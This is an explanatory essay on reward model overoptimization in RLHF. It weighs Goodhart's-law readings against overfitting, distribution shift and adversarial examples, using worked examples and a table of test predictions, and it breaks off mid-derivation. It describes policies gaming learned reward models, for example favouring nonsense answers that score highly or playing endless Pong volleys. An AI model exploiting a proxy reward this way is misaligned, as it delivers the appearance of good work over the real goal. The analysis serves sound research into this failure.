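# Did early reward model exploitation confirm Goodhart theory, or was it ordinary overfitting?

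## Reward models and the rival explanations

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when a machine learning system trains against a learned stand-in for human judgement. Researchers first train a neural network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that it gives each output a numerical score. A second system, the policy, which may be a game-playing agent or a language model, then trains to raise that score. At first the policy also improves by the standard that the score stands in for, such as points in a game or the opinion of human judges. Then its performance by that standard, the true score, falls while the reward model's score, the proxy score, keeps rising.

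Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind saw this pattern several times between 2017 and 2022, and its cause has been debated since. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had already developed the adage into a theory with four mechanisms. A rival explanation that doesn't need this theory is that the reward model overfitted its data, received inputs unlike any in its training, or had weak spots of the kind that image classifiers also have, all of which a careful engineer could fix. Faults caused by a small model and a small dataset should fade as both grow, whereas Goodhart's law would still apply to better reward models and stronger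 optimizers.

### From human choices to a score

The experiments used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but there is no formula for how good a summary or a backflip is, and a person cannot grade every attempt in the thousands of hours of practice the policy needs.

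In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human judgements. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, declared a tie, or declined to compare them. A network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the agent trained to maximize that reward. Judging and training happened at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent changed.

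Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked in batches instead. They began with a language model that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and then took three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They drew summaries of the same post from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the original human summaries, and asked labelers which of two was better.
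2. Fit the reward model. They took the fine-tuned language model, added an output layer that gives a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices.
3. Optimize the policy. They trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The cycle can repeat with samples from the new policy, but within each cycle the reward model gets no new labels while the policy trains against it. If the reward model has a mistake that raises scores, nothing will correct it during that cycle.

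Both groups fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two outputs. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that the person will choose A. A lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimize its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding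 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and researchers fix the zero point by convention. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the lead.

A reward model is trained to predict labelers' choices, using outputs that existed at the time of labeling. Each of these facts allows a different explanation of what goes wrong.

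### Optimizing the policy and measuring its drift

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. The language-model experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small adjustments. Best-of-*n* is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. It draws *n* outputs for the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* optimizes more strongly against the reward model.

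To measure how far either method has moved the outputs, researchers use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence can be estimated by sampling outputs from the optimized policy, calculating how many times likelier optimization has made each one, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence between two identical policies is zero.

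For best-of-*n*, much of the literature computes the divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true value. They give the example of a policy with only two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-4 returns the bad output only when all four draws are bad, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. As *n* grows, the true value never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when *n* is small enough that the same output rarely appears twice among the draws. Long passages of text are much more likely to meet this condition than one-word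 answers.

Most reinforcement learning setups also charge the policy for drifting. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the output and β the strength of the KL penalty. They gave two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. How much it does depends on β. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic set it to 0.001 with divergences that typically stayed below 100 nats. That costs the policy at most a tenth of a point, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%, and they suspected that they could have done without it. Gao and colleagues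 set it to zero in most of their runs.

Even a strong penalty does not cancel out a scoring error. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales. With β = 1, an output that the reward model overrates by five points becomes about 148 times more likely than it would have been with a correct score. With β = 0.5, the factor exceeds 22,000.

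### Explanations that could each be wrong

Overfitting in the narrow sense means that a model does better on its training data than on new data from the same distribution. This explanation of reward model failure is easy to test. If it is correct, the reward model's loss should be higher on held-out comparisons than on training comparisons, and closing that gap should remove the decline in true score. If a policy exploits a reward model that has no such gap, narrow overfitting did not cause the failure.

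Distribution shift occurs when a model receives inputs distributed differently from its training data. On this account, the reward model may score familiar outputs accurately, and problems start because optimization moves the policy away from them. The second reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for their KL penalty assumes this account. The account would be wrong if the reward model erred just as badly on familiar outputs, or if adding fresh labels for the policy's new outputs did not change the decline.

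Calling an output an adversarial example is a stronger claim than attributing its score to distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that a model scores badly wrong although it would not mislead a person. On this account, the reward model's errors are concentrated in particular regions of the output space, and the optimizer ends up there because those regions score highest. The model should then score equally unfamiliar outputs much more accurately when nobody has optimized them. If the errors are instead spread evenly over unfamiliar outputs, distribution shift is enough to explain them.

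It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a real case. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Their reward models strongly favoured the wrong answer. The researchers suggested that human-written text lay outside the training distribution, which contained only model-written text, and they also took the case as a sign that the reward models were not adversarially robust. But no search for high reward produced the wrong answer, and a person who did not know the number of electors might well have preferred it too.

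On the faulty-labels explanation, the reward model predicts the labelers correctly, but the labelers fail to record what the designers wanted because they misread the task, tire, or are misled by appearances. If this explanation is right, the decline should disappear when a program issues every label without error and also supplies the true score. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch between labels and intentions as a separate source of overoptimization, which their simulated setup leaves out.

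Engineering faults are defects in the implementation, such as a bug, a badly chosen setting or an unstable training run, and need not involve the reward model. A fault in the learning algorithm would usually hold down the proxy score too, so a smooth rise in the proxy is some evidence against one. Best-of-*n* is a better check because it has no training loop to become unstable. If a decline appears under both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, in independent implementations, it is hard to attribute to a bug.

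The Goodhart reading makes the amount of optimization the central variable. Its four mechanisms are these:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the proxy's random error.
- Extremal: optimization reaches a region where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy correlates with the goal, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.
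- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal causes the link between proxy and goal to fail.

The Goodhart reading would be weakened if the decline depended on one removable defect and bore no regular relation to how hard the policy had optimized. But it is more flexible than its rivals. Gao and colleagues count a reward model's failures outside its training distribution as extremal Goodhart. They also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on everything else. Attributing the decline to distribution shift therefore doesn't refute someone who accepts those classifications. The disagreement is over whether Goodhart theory predicts anything that the ordinary explanations do not.

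### Three uses of "overfitting"

The word "overfitting" does three different jobs in this literature, and some of the quarrel comes from mixing them.

In its oldest, narrow sense, "overfitting" means that the reward model fits its training comparisons better than it predicts new ones. Researchers watched for this from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models together and held out a fraction 1/e of the data (about 37%) for each. They tuned the regularization, a penalty on large parameters, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Gao and colleagues reserved 10,000 of their 100,000 comparisons for the same purpose.

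"Overfitting" can also mean that the policy overfits the reward model, as researchers can overfit a test set by reusing it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how that happens. A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate only while the models under test do not depend on it. When an analyst uses one result to choose the next model, information about the held-out set influences the choice, and the analyst can end up with a model that fits the quirks of the held-out examples. The paper proposes limiting that information. When a result on the training data agrees with the held-out set, the analyst learns only that it agrees, a single bit. RLHF has no such limit, since the policy receives the reward model's full score for every output it tries.

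Leakage of this sort is a hypothesis that needs testing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for about a decade. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (fitting to the old test set), a distribution gap (systematic differences in the new images) and a generalization gap (chance in the draw of new images). With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for about one point. If adaptivity were the cause, as nearly everyone found plausible, newer classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because they came from more years of tuning on the old ones. Instead, each point of progress on the old test set went with about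 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the test set was an unlikely cause of the drop.

Bai and colleagues devised a comparable test for reward models. They split their comparison data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored the results with the other. A gap that opens between the two scores measures what they called overfitting relative to the training reward model. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) applies the same word to the same kind of gap under best-of-*n*, so this use remains current. The test detects errors that come from how the comparisons happened to be split. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the two reward models may also share mistakes, which would not show up in the gap.

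In its loose sense, "overfitting" covers any case where a proxy rises while the goal falls. Stiennon and colleagues use the word this way when they write in a figure caption that optimization against the reward model "eventually overfits". The figure plots human preference against the reward model's prediction, and includes neither a second sample from the training distribution nor a second reward model. The policies did overfit in this sense, but the label only describes the curve and doesn't explain it.

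### A reward model with no gap that still fails

An invented example shows how much the loose use can differ from the other two. A starting policy writes three kinds of answer. Almost half are poor, with a true score of 0, and almost half are good, with a true score of 1. One in 10,000 contains a repeated nonsense phrase that makes it worthless, with a true score of −5. The reward model scores the poor and good answers exactly right, but it is too small to represent the exception and gives the nonsense answers +5.

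Now check this reward model on held-out comparisons between answers from the same policy, with labelers who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the true scores. About two comparisons in 10,000 involve a nonsense answer. They add less than 0.001 to an average loss of about 0.64. Nonsense is just as rare in the training comparisons, so the expected loss is the same there, and the reward model has not overfitted in the narrow sense. Best-of-*n* against it gives the following averages:

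| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Chance that a nonsense answer wins | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.53 | −2.79 |

The true score doubles and then collapses, while the proxy score keeps rising. The held-out loss did not reveal the problem because it averages over the starting policy's typical outputs, whereas best-of-*n* selects the output with the highest proxy score. If the reward model's error comes from its size, a second model of the same size fitted to different comparisons would share that error, so the split-data test would not detect it either.

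Narrow overfitting cannot explain this example, but several other explanations still fit. The share of nonsense answers among the policy's outputs rose from one in 10,000 to 63%, which is distribution shift. A search found inputs that fool the reward model but would fool no person, which makes them adversarial examples. The relation between proxy and goal also broke down at the top of the range, as extremal Goodhart describes. Evidence for one of these labels is therefore not necessarily evidence against the others. The example also proves only that such a failure is possible. Real reward models usually have some gap, and how much of the damage that gap explains has to be measured.

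### Lambert's distinction

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he has since revised, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. In the chapter *Over Optimization*, he reserves "overfitting" for a model that memorizes training examples, so that its accuracy improves on the training data and worsens on held-out data, with both figures measuring the same task. In over-optimization, the model does get better at the proxy objective, but the proxy was never quite the right objective. His July 2026 teaching slides, *Lecture 9*, add that the proxy score improves on the validation set too, and that the problem is the metric rather than generalization.

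The invented example supports Lambert, because a held-out comparison would not have exposed that reward model and the policy was excellent at what the score rewarded. His own material supports him less clearly. To illustrate over-optimization, he reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which two reward models, trained on different halves of the data, estimate the same crowdworkers' preferences. By his definition, a gap between their scores looks like overfitting. His list of possible causes also includes a reward model that overfits its training set. In the Manning edition of a later chapter, *Regularization*, he describes over-optimization in terms of generalization, as learning so much from a reward that performance outside the training distribution drops.

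Much of the tension goes away if we consider the policy's generalization separately from the reward model's. A policy that earns high proxy scores on new prompts has generalized beyond the prompts it was trained on. The reward model producing those scores may still be generalizing badly, because the policy's new outputs are unlike anything the labelers compared. Lambert's distinction describes the policy well, but it does not rule out the ordinary explanation that the reward model learned too little from too few comparisons. Most of the deflationary explanations are about the reward model.

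## What Goodhart theory predicted, and what would count as evidence

Lambert's distinction is about what to call the failure. A separate question is whether Goodhart theory predicted anything about reward models that ordinary machine learning did not, and the answer depends partly on dates. Christiano and colleagues published their experiment in June 2017, before the taxonomy of four mechanisms appeared on 30 December 2017 and its formal version in March 2018. Some of the ideas behind the taxonomy are much older.

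### From monetary policy to machine learning

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Davies recounts in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the British money supply had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity until policymakers tried to steer the economy with it. The familiar adage about measures and targets is Marilyn Strathern's later paraphrase, and it claims more than Goodhart did. Davies points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, yet the temperature remains a good measure of what it controls.

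Goodhart theory also draws on decision analysis. Under the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference entry by the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate will be a losing one about 90% of the time.

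Yudkowsky combined this with Goodhart's law. He argued that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy will seek out the places where the proxy overstates the goal, even without ill intent. He expected the problem to get worse as the agent became more powerful, because it would search a larger space and find smaller flaws. He also conceded that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) dates the entry to 2017, and readers were commenting on it by October of that year, so it may or may not predate the first reward model experiment.

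Two other ideas behind the theory are certainly older. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, cites Amodei and colleagues (2016) on wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. It also explains the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015 as a way to limit how hard a system optimizes. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of options that its designers trust, keeps only the top fraction *f* by proxy score, and picks one of those at random. If the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is at most *c*, the proxy score overestimates the chosen option's value by at most *c*/*f* on average.

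The reward model that overrated a nonsense phrase shows how this bound works. It gave ten points too many to one answer in 10,000, so its average error was 0.001. Picking from the top 1% of answers limits the expected overestimate to 0.1 points, and picking from the top 0.01% raises the limit to 10. The expected overestimate reaches both limits here because the nonsense answers have the highest scores. By 2015, then, there was a general reason to expect that errors too rare to matter on average, whatever their source, could do damage under strong selection.

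### Four mechanisms and their models

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, divided these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. An earlier version, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, had no causal category; other posts were citing it by October 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then gave a simple model for each mechanism. They acknowledged that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Below, *U* is the proxy and *V* is the goal.

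Regressional Goodhart needs only noise. The proxy equals the goal plus a random error, *U* = *V* + *X*. If *V* and *X* are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, u$$

If the goal and the noise have equal variances, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and an output that scores 6 is worth 3. The gap between score and true value grows, but the average true value never falls. Garrabrant therefore advised choosing the highest-scoring option when this is the only mechanism at work. Normally distributed noise alone cannot cause overoptimization, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that heavier-tailed errors can make optimization counterproductive.

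A better estimate can sometimes remove the noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the goal has a variance of 1, and the proxy is the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. An option that scores 9.5 is then almost certainly worth −0.5, while one that scores −8.5 is almost certainly worth 1.5. Someone who knows how the noise works would choose the second option.

Extremal Goodhart can produce a real decline. Garrabrant's example starts with two quantities that follow a correlated normal distribution, then excludes every point outside a circle. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the largest *U*. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 before the cut and the circle has a radius of 3.

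| Proxy value *U* | How often a draw exceeds it | Average goal *V* at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 |
| 2.8 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.85 |
| 2.95 | 1 in 8 million | 0.38 |

For moderate values of *U*, the correlation determines *V*, and more selection improves both. Near the edge, the circle rules out large values of *V*, and at *U* = 3 the only possible value is zero. This decline comes entirely from the limits on which combinations of *U* and *V* are possible, since the example has no trained model that could have overfitted. The decline is mild, because even unlimited optimization only returns *V* to zero, the average for an unselected draw.

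*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a more severe example. *U* is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and *V* equals *U* except at 1,000, where *V* is 0. Choosing the sample with the highest *U* selects this exception 1% of the time with 10 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000.

Manheim and Garrabrant split the extremal category in two. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is an approximation that works well where people observed it and poorly elsewhere. Suppose an optimizer controls a quantity *s*, the goal is *s* − 0.01*s*³, and someone who has only seen values between −1 and 1 adopts *s* itself as the proxy. Within that range the error never exceeds 0.01. As the optimizer raises *s*, the goal climbs to about 3.8 near *s* = 5.8, returns to zero at *s* = 10 and then becomes negative. In a "change in regime", the proxy is correct throughout the observed region but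 the relation itself differs beyond some threshold *a*:

$$V = \begin{cases} U + x & \text{if } U \le a \\ U + y & \text{if } U > a \end{cases}$$

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. The two kinds require different repairs to a reward model. A larger network or more precise data may fix model insufficiency, even if the data come from the familiar region. After a regime change, only information from beyond the threshold helps.

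Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system rather than select from it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on an intermediate step between them, and on the proxy itself. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes a shared cause of two test scores, so that one score tells us less about the other, while a teacher who alters the grades changes only the proxy. Garrabrant's test for this mechanism is whether the effect disappears when we sample cases that already have a high proxy value instead of forcing the value up. He admitted in 2017 that he could not think of a good example from AI.

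Manheim and Garrabrant model adversarial Goodhart by adding a second agent with its own goal, *W*. The designer selects for *U* = *V* + *X*. The agent knows this and selects beforehand for the product *W* × *X*, which leaves cases where *W* and *X* are both high or both low. When the designer then picks a high *U*, this favours a high *X* and so unintentionally favours a high *W*. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, since people respond to the measures that others use on them. The model requires the agent to choose its strategy based on the designer's. A frozen reward model does not do this, but it is harder to say whether a policy in training does.

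*Embedded Agency* adds that regressional effects should appear first as optimization grows stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. It compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures should involve sharp changes in behaviour, often with little or no warning at lower levels of optimization.

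### What the theory could have predicted

The taxonomy could not have predicted the results of June 2017 because it did not exist yet. Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse and the quantilizer bound were already available. A reader could have concluded from them that a learned reward would overstate the quality of highly optimized behaviour, and that the overstatement might become serious, but would have had no reason to expect the true score to fall at any particular point.

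The reward model experiments of 2018, 2020 and 2022 came late enough to test the full taxonomy, which explained how the true score could decline and gave an example. But its predictions were qualitative. It gave no way to calculate how far a policy could move from its starting point before the true score fell, or how that distance depends on the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas for their 2022 curves by experimenting with the data, and used the taxonomy only to interpret the result.

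Alignment theorists were also not the only people who expected trouble. The KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used was partly a precaution against distribution shift, which any engineer could have taken without reading about Goodhart's law. The taxonomy's early date therefore gives it no advantage over this ordinary explanation.

### When the definitions overlap

The larger difficulty is that the theory's definitions cover most of the rival explanations. Garrabrant's 2017 post classifies many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart. The 2018 paper with Manheim instead gives underfitting as the typical machine learning case, where someone fits too simple a curve because the finer terms look negligible in the data. It also describes "out of sample prediction" as a form of extremal Goodhart, which would include distribution shift. A reward model can therefore count as an example of the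 same mechanism whether it overfits its labels, underfits them or receives unfamiliar inputs.

Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, suggested an answer to Yudkowsky's open question about when the curse applies. If the proxy is a neural network that estimates some abstract feature, an AI can manipulate the network's input to raise the estimate. Mind called this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". The comment dates from 28 October, two months before the taxonomy, so the idea that Goodhart's Curse might be a known weakness of neural networks under another name is about as old as the theory.

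In a 2022 essay, machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein linked overfitting to Goodhart's law, as Gao and colleagues did that year, but he distinguished the two. He used "overfitting" to mean that performance on the proxy becomes better than performance on the goal. If performance on the goal gets worse in absolute terms, he considered that "not simply overfitting" but the strong version of Goodhart's law. He added that the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal widens, but not why performance on the goal declines.

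Sohl-Dickstein's distinction turns a question of definition into one of measurement. If the true score merely stops rising while the proxy climbs, the weaker term is enough. If the true score ends below its earlier peak, there is some further cause. He proposed an ordinary one, arguing that extreme failures often occur when a model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the proxy task. He demonstrated this by fitting models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten data points. The smallest approximates the points smoothly and the largest passes through them smoothly, but the ten-parameter model can pass through them all only by swinging wildly between them. On this view, a larger model can prevent even the strong version of Goodhart's law, so someone could accept his name for the decline and still expect engineering to fix it.

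*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example that, like the nonsense phrase, fits several labels. A system can give three answers with acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two each make up 49% of its outputs, and the third makes up 2%. The proxy combines acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, and assigns scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the system's ordinary outputs, the proxy correlates with acceptability at 0.88, but the worst answer has the highest score. The failure resembles causal Goodhart as well as extremal Goodhart, since raising the irrelevant feature raises the proxy without improving the answer. An engineer could simply say that the reward model learned the wrong feature.

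People who discussed the taxonomy online raised the same concern. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart. If players' average ability keeps rising with height across the whole range, height is as good a measure for the tallest players as for everyone else, and the only loss comes from imperfect measurement. The post would use the name only for failures beyond that unavoidable error. It also calls the adversarial category too broad and notes that, because some categories are based on statistics and others on agents, it is hard to show that they cover everything without overlapping. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had refined several of the categories and had already described the adversarial one as needing more work. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) similarly objects that the taxonomy mixes the mechanisms of failure with the processes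 that bring them about.

Broad categories are fine for a checklist of things that can go wrong, but they become a problem when we cite an experiment as confirmation. Suppose researchers proved either that a reward model's memorization of its labels was the only cause of a fall in the true score, or that memorization played no part. Someone who defines overfitting as a kind of Goodhart effect would count either result as a success for the theory. No finding about memorization could favour the theory over the overfitting explanation, because the theory contains that explanation. The theory is safer in the same way that "it will rain this week" is a safer forecast than "it will rain on Tuesday", but rain on Tuesday gives us no grounds to prefer the broader forecast.

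### Claims that could turn out false

A fair comparison needs a version of the theory that excludes its rivals. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that maximizing a proxy improves the goal less than maximizing the goal itself, which is true by definition. The second is that, under strong maximization of the proxy, the goal improves more slowly and then declines, which need not be true. *All I know is Goodhart* likewise distinguishes the existence of a proxy from the harm of maximizing it too much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the second claim about trained agents, stating that optimization improves the true objective until that objective's correlation with the proxy breaks down, and then makes it worse.

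A rise followed by a fall is a real prediction, but overfitting, distribution shift and adversarial examples can all produce one. These claims are more specific:

1. The true score still falls when the reward model predicts held-out comparisons as well as its training comparisons.
2. It also falls when the proxy is a fixed formula that nobody fitted to labels.
3. The decline depends in a regular way on the amount of optimization, under more than one optimization method.
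4. A more capable optimizer does more damage against the same proxy.
5. The four mechanisms appear in the order that *Embedded Agency* gives.

The first would rule out only narrow overfitting. The second is more informative because it removes the reward model. The third counts against an isolated bug, but not against distribution shift, which could also grow steadily as the policy moves away from its starting point. A smooth decline would even fit slightly poorly with the extremal account in *Embedded Agency*, which emphasizes sudden changes. The fourth comes directly from Yudkowsky's entry and bears most on future AI systems. The fifth would require researchers to tell the mechanisms apart in a real model, which is difficult because they overlap.

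We learn more from an experiment when the two accounts make more different predictions about it. Suppose that, before an experiment, a rise and fall in the true score has a probability of 90% under the Goodhart account and 85% under the ordinary explanations. Someone who started at 50% on the Goodhart account should move to about 51% after seeing that result. It shows that the failure is real, but it hardly helps us decide between the accounts. If the probability under the ordinary explanations had been only 30%, the same result would have raised the Goodhart account to 75%.

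### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the decline in true score should change when researchers vary only one part of the experiment. The last column is for the narrower theory, which holds that some decline would remain even after researchers removed the ordinary faults. The entries are inferences from the definitions, since hardly anyone wrote down such predictions beforehand.

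| What changes | Narrow overfitting | Distribution shift | Adversarial examples | Narrower Goodhart theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More passes over the same labels | Larger decline | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More labels of the same kind | Decline shrinks, then disappears | Some help, but the labels still cover old outputs | Some help, but such data rarely include the weak spots | Decline comes later |
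| Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs | No more help than equally many labels of the old kind | Large improvement | Repairs the weak spots found so far | Decline comes later, and returns under stronger optimization |
| A larger reward model | Larger decline, unless the model is big enough to fit smoothly | Some help if it extrapolates better | Improvement if the weak spots come from small size | Decline comes later |
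| A fixed formula as proxy | No decline | No decline | Decline if a search can fool the formula | Decline |
| A larger policy | No change | No change at equal distance from the start | Earlier decline if it searches better | Earlier decline |
| Best-of-*n* instead of reinforcement learning | Decline remains | Smaller decline, since the starting policy could have written every output | Smaller decline, since it finds only weak spots the starting policy already reaches | Decline remains, unless the mechanism is causal |

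Faulty labels and engineering faults do not need their own columns. If labelers made consistent mistakes, more labels, fresh labels and larger reward models will all reproduce them, but a formula that uses no labels will avoid them. A bug in the reinforcement learning code affects only the last row, because best-of-*n* does not use that code.

Adding labels and enlarging the reward model are the easiest changes for researchers to make, but they are poor tests because nearly every explanation allows them to help. Goodhart theory differs mainly in predicting that a decline would still come later, and researchers who don't find one may have stopped optimizing too soon. The prediction is testable only if they say in advance how far they will optimize. Labels on new outputs make a better test, provided that a second group of researchers, or a second run, receives the same number of labels on old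 outputs. If both sets help equally, that counts against distribution shift, and if the labels on new outputs help much more, that counts against narrow overfitting.

The fixed formula gives the clearest contrast between fitting errors and Goodhart's law. Someone who favours distribution shift could reasonably answer that people had checked the formula only on ordinary outputs, so it too was being used outside its proper range. But they would then have to give up the claim that the failure comes from training a network on too few comparisons, which is the part of the deflationary case that implies an engineering fix.

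Comparing policies of different sizes is the most direct test of Yudkowsky's prediction. Gao and colleagues thought beforehand that a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this expectation by proving that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that a proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. An experiment with two sizes of language model could therefore miss the effect if both models are limited enough for the proxy to remain useful. If the larger policy did more damage, that would be good evidence for the theory, but if it did no more damage, that would count against the theory only for models of about that size.

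## Atari and simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues came close to running the comparison between old labels and fresh ones. In one of their six ablations, tests that change or remove part of a method to see how much that part contributed, they stopped collecting new labels once training was under way. A year later, a team with several of the same members froze reward models that had already produced good agents and trained new agents against them.

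### Labels from the start of training only

The agents moved simulated robots or played Atari games without access to the true reward. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model could not use it. In the ablations, a program they called a synthetic oracle replaced the human judge and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

In the normal version, the oracle first compared clips of an untrained policy and then clips of the policy as it improved. On the robotics tasks, the untrained policy supplied a quarter of the comparisons. In the ablated version, all the comparisons came from the start of training. Both versions used 700 labels on each robotics task. On the Atari games, the normal version used 5,500 labels and the ablated version used 5,000. The published curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari.

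The version with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to "the nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that how often the agent reached each situation, and what it did there, changed as it learned. They concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part led to bizarre behaviour.

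To make this more precise, write η^π(*s*, *a*) for the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

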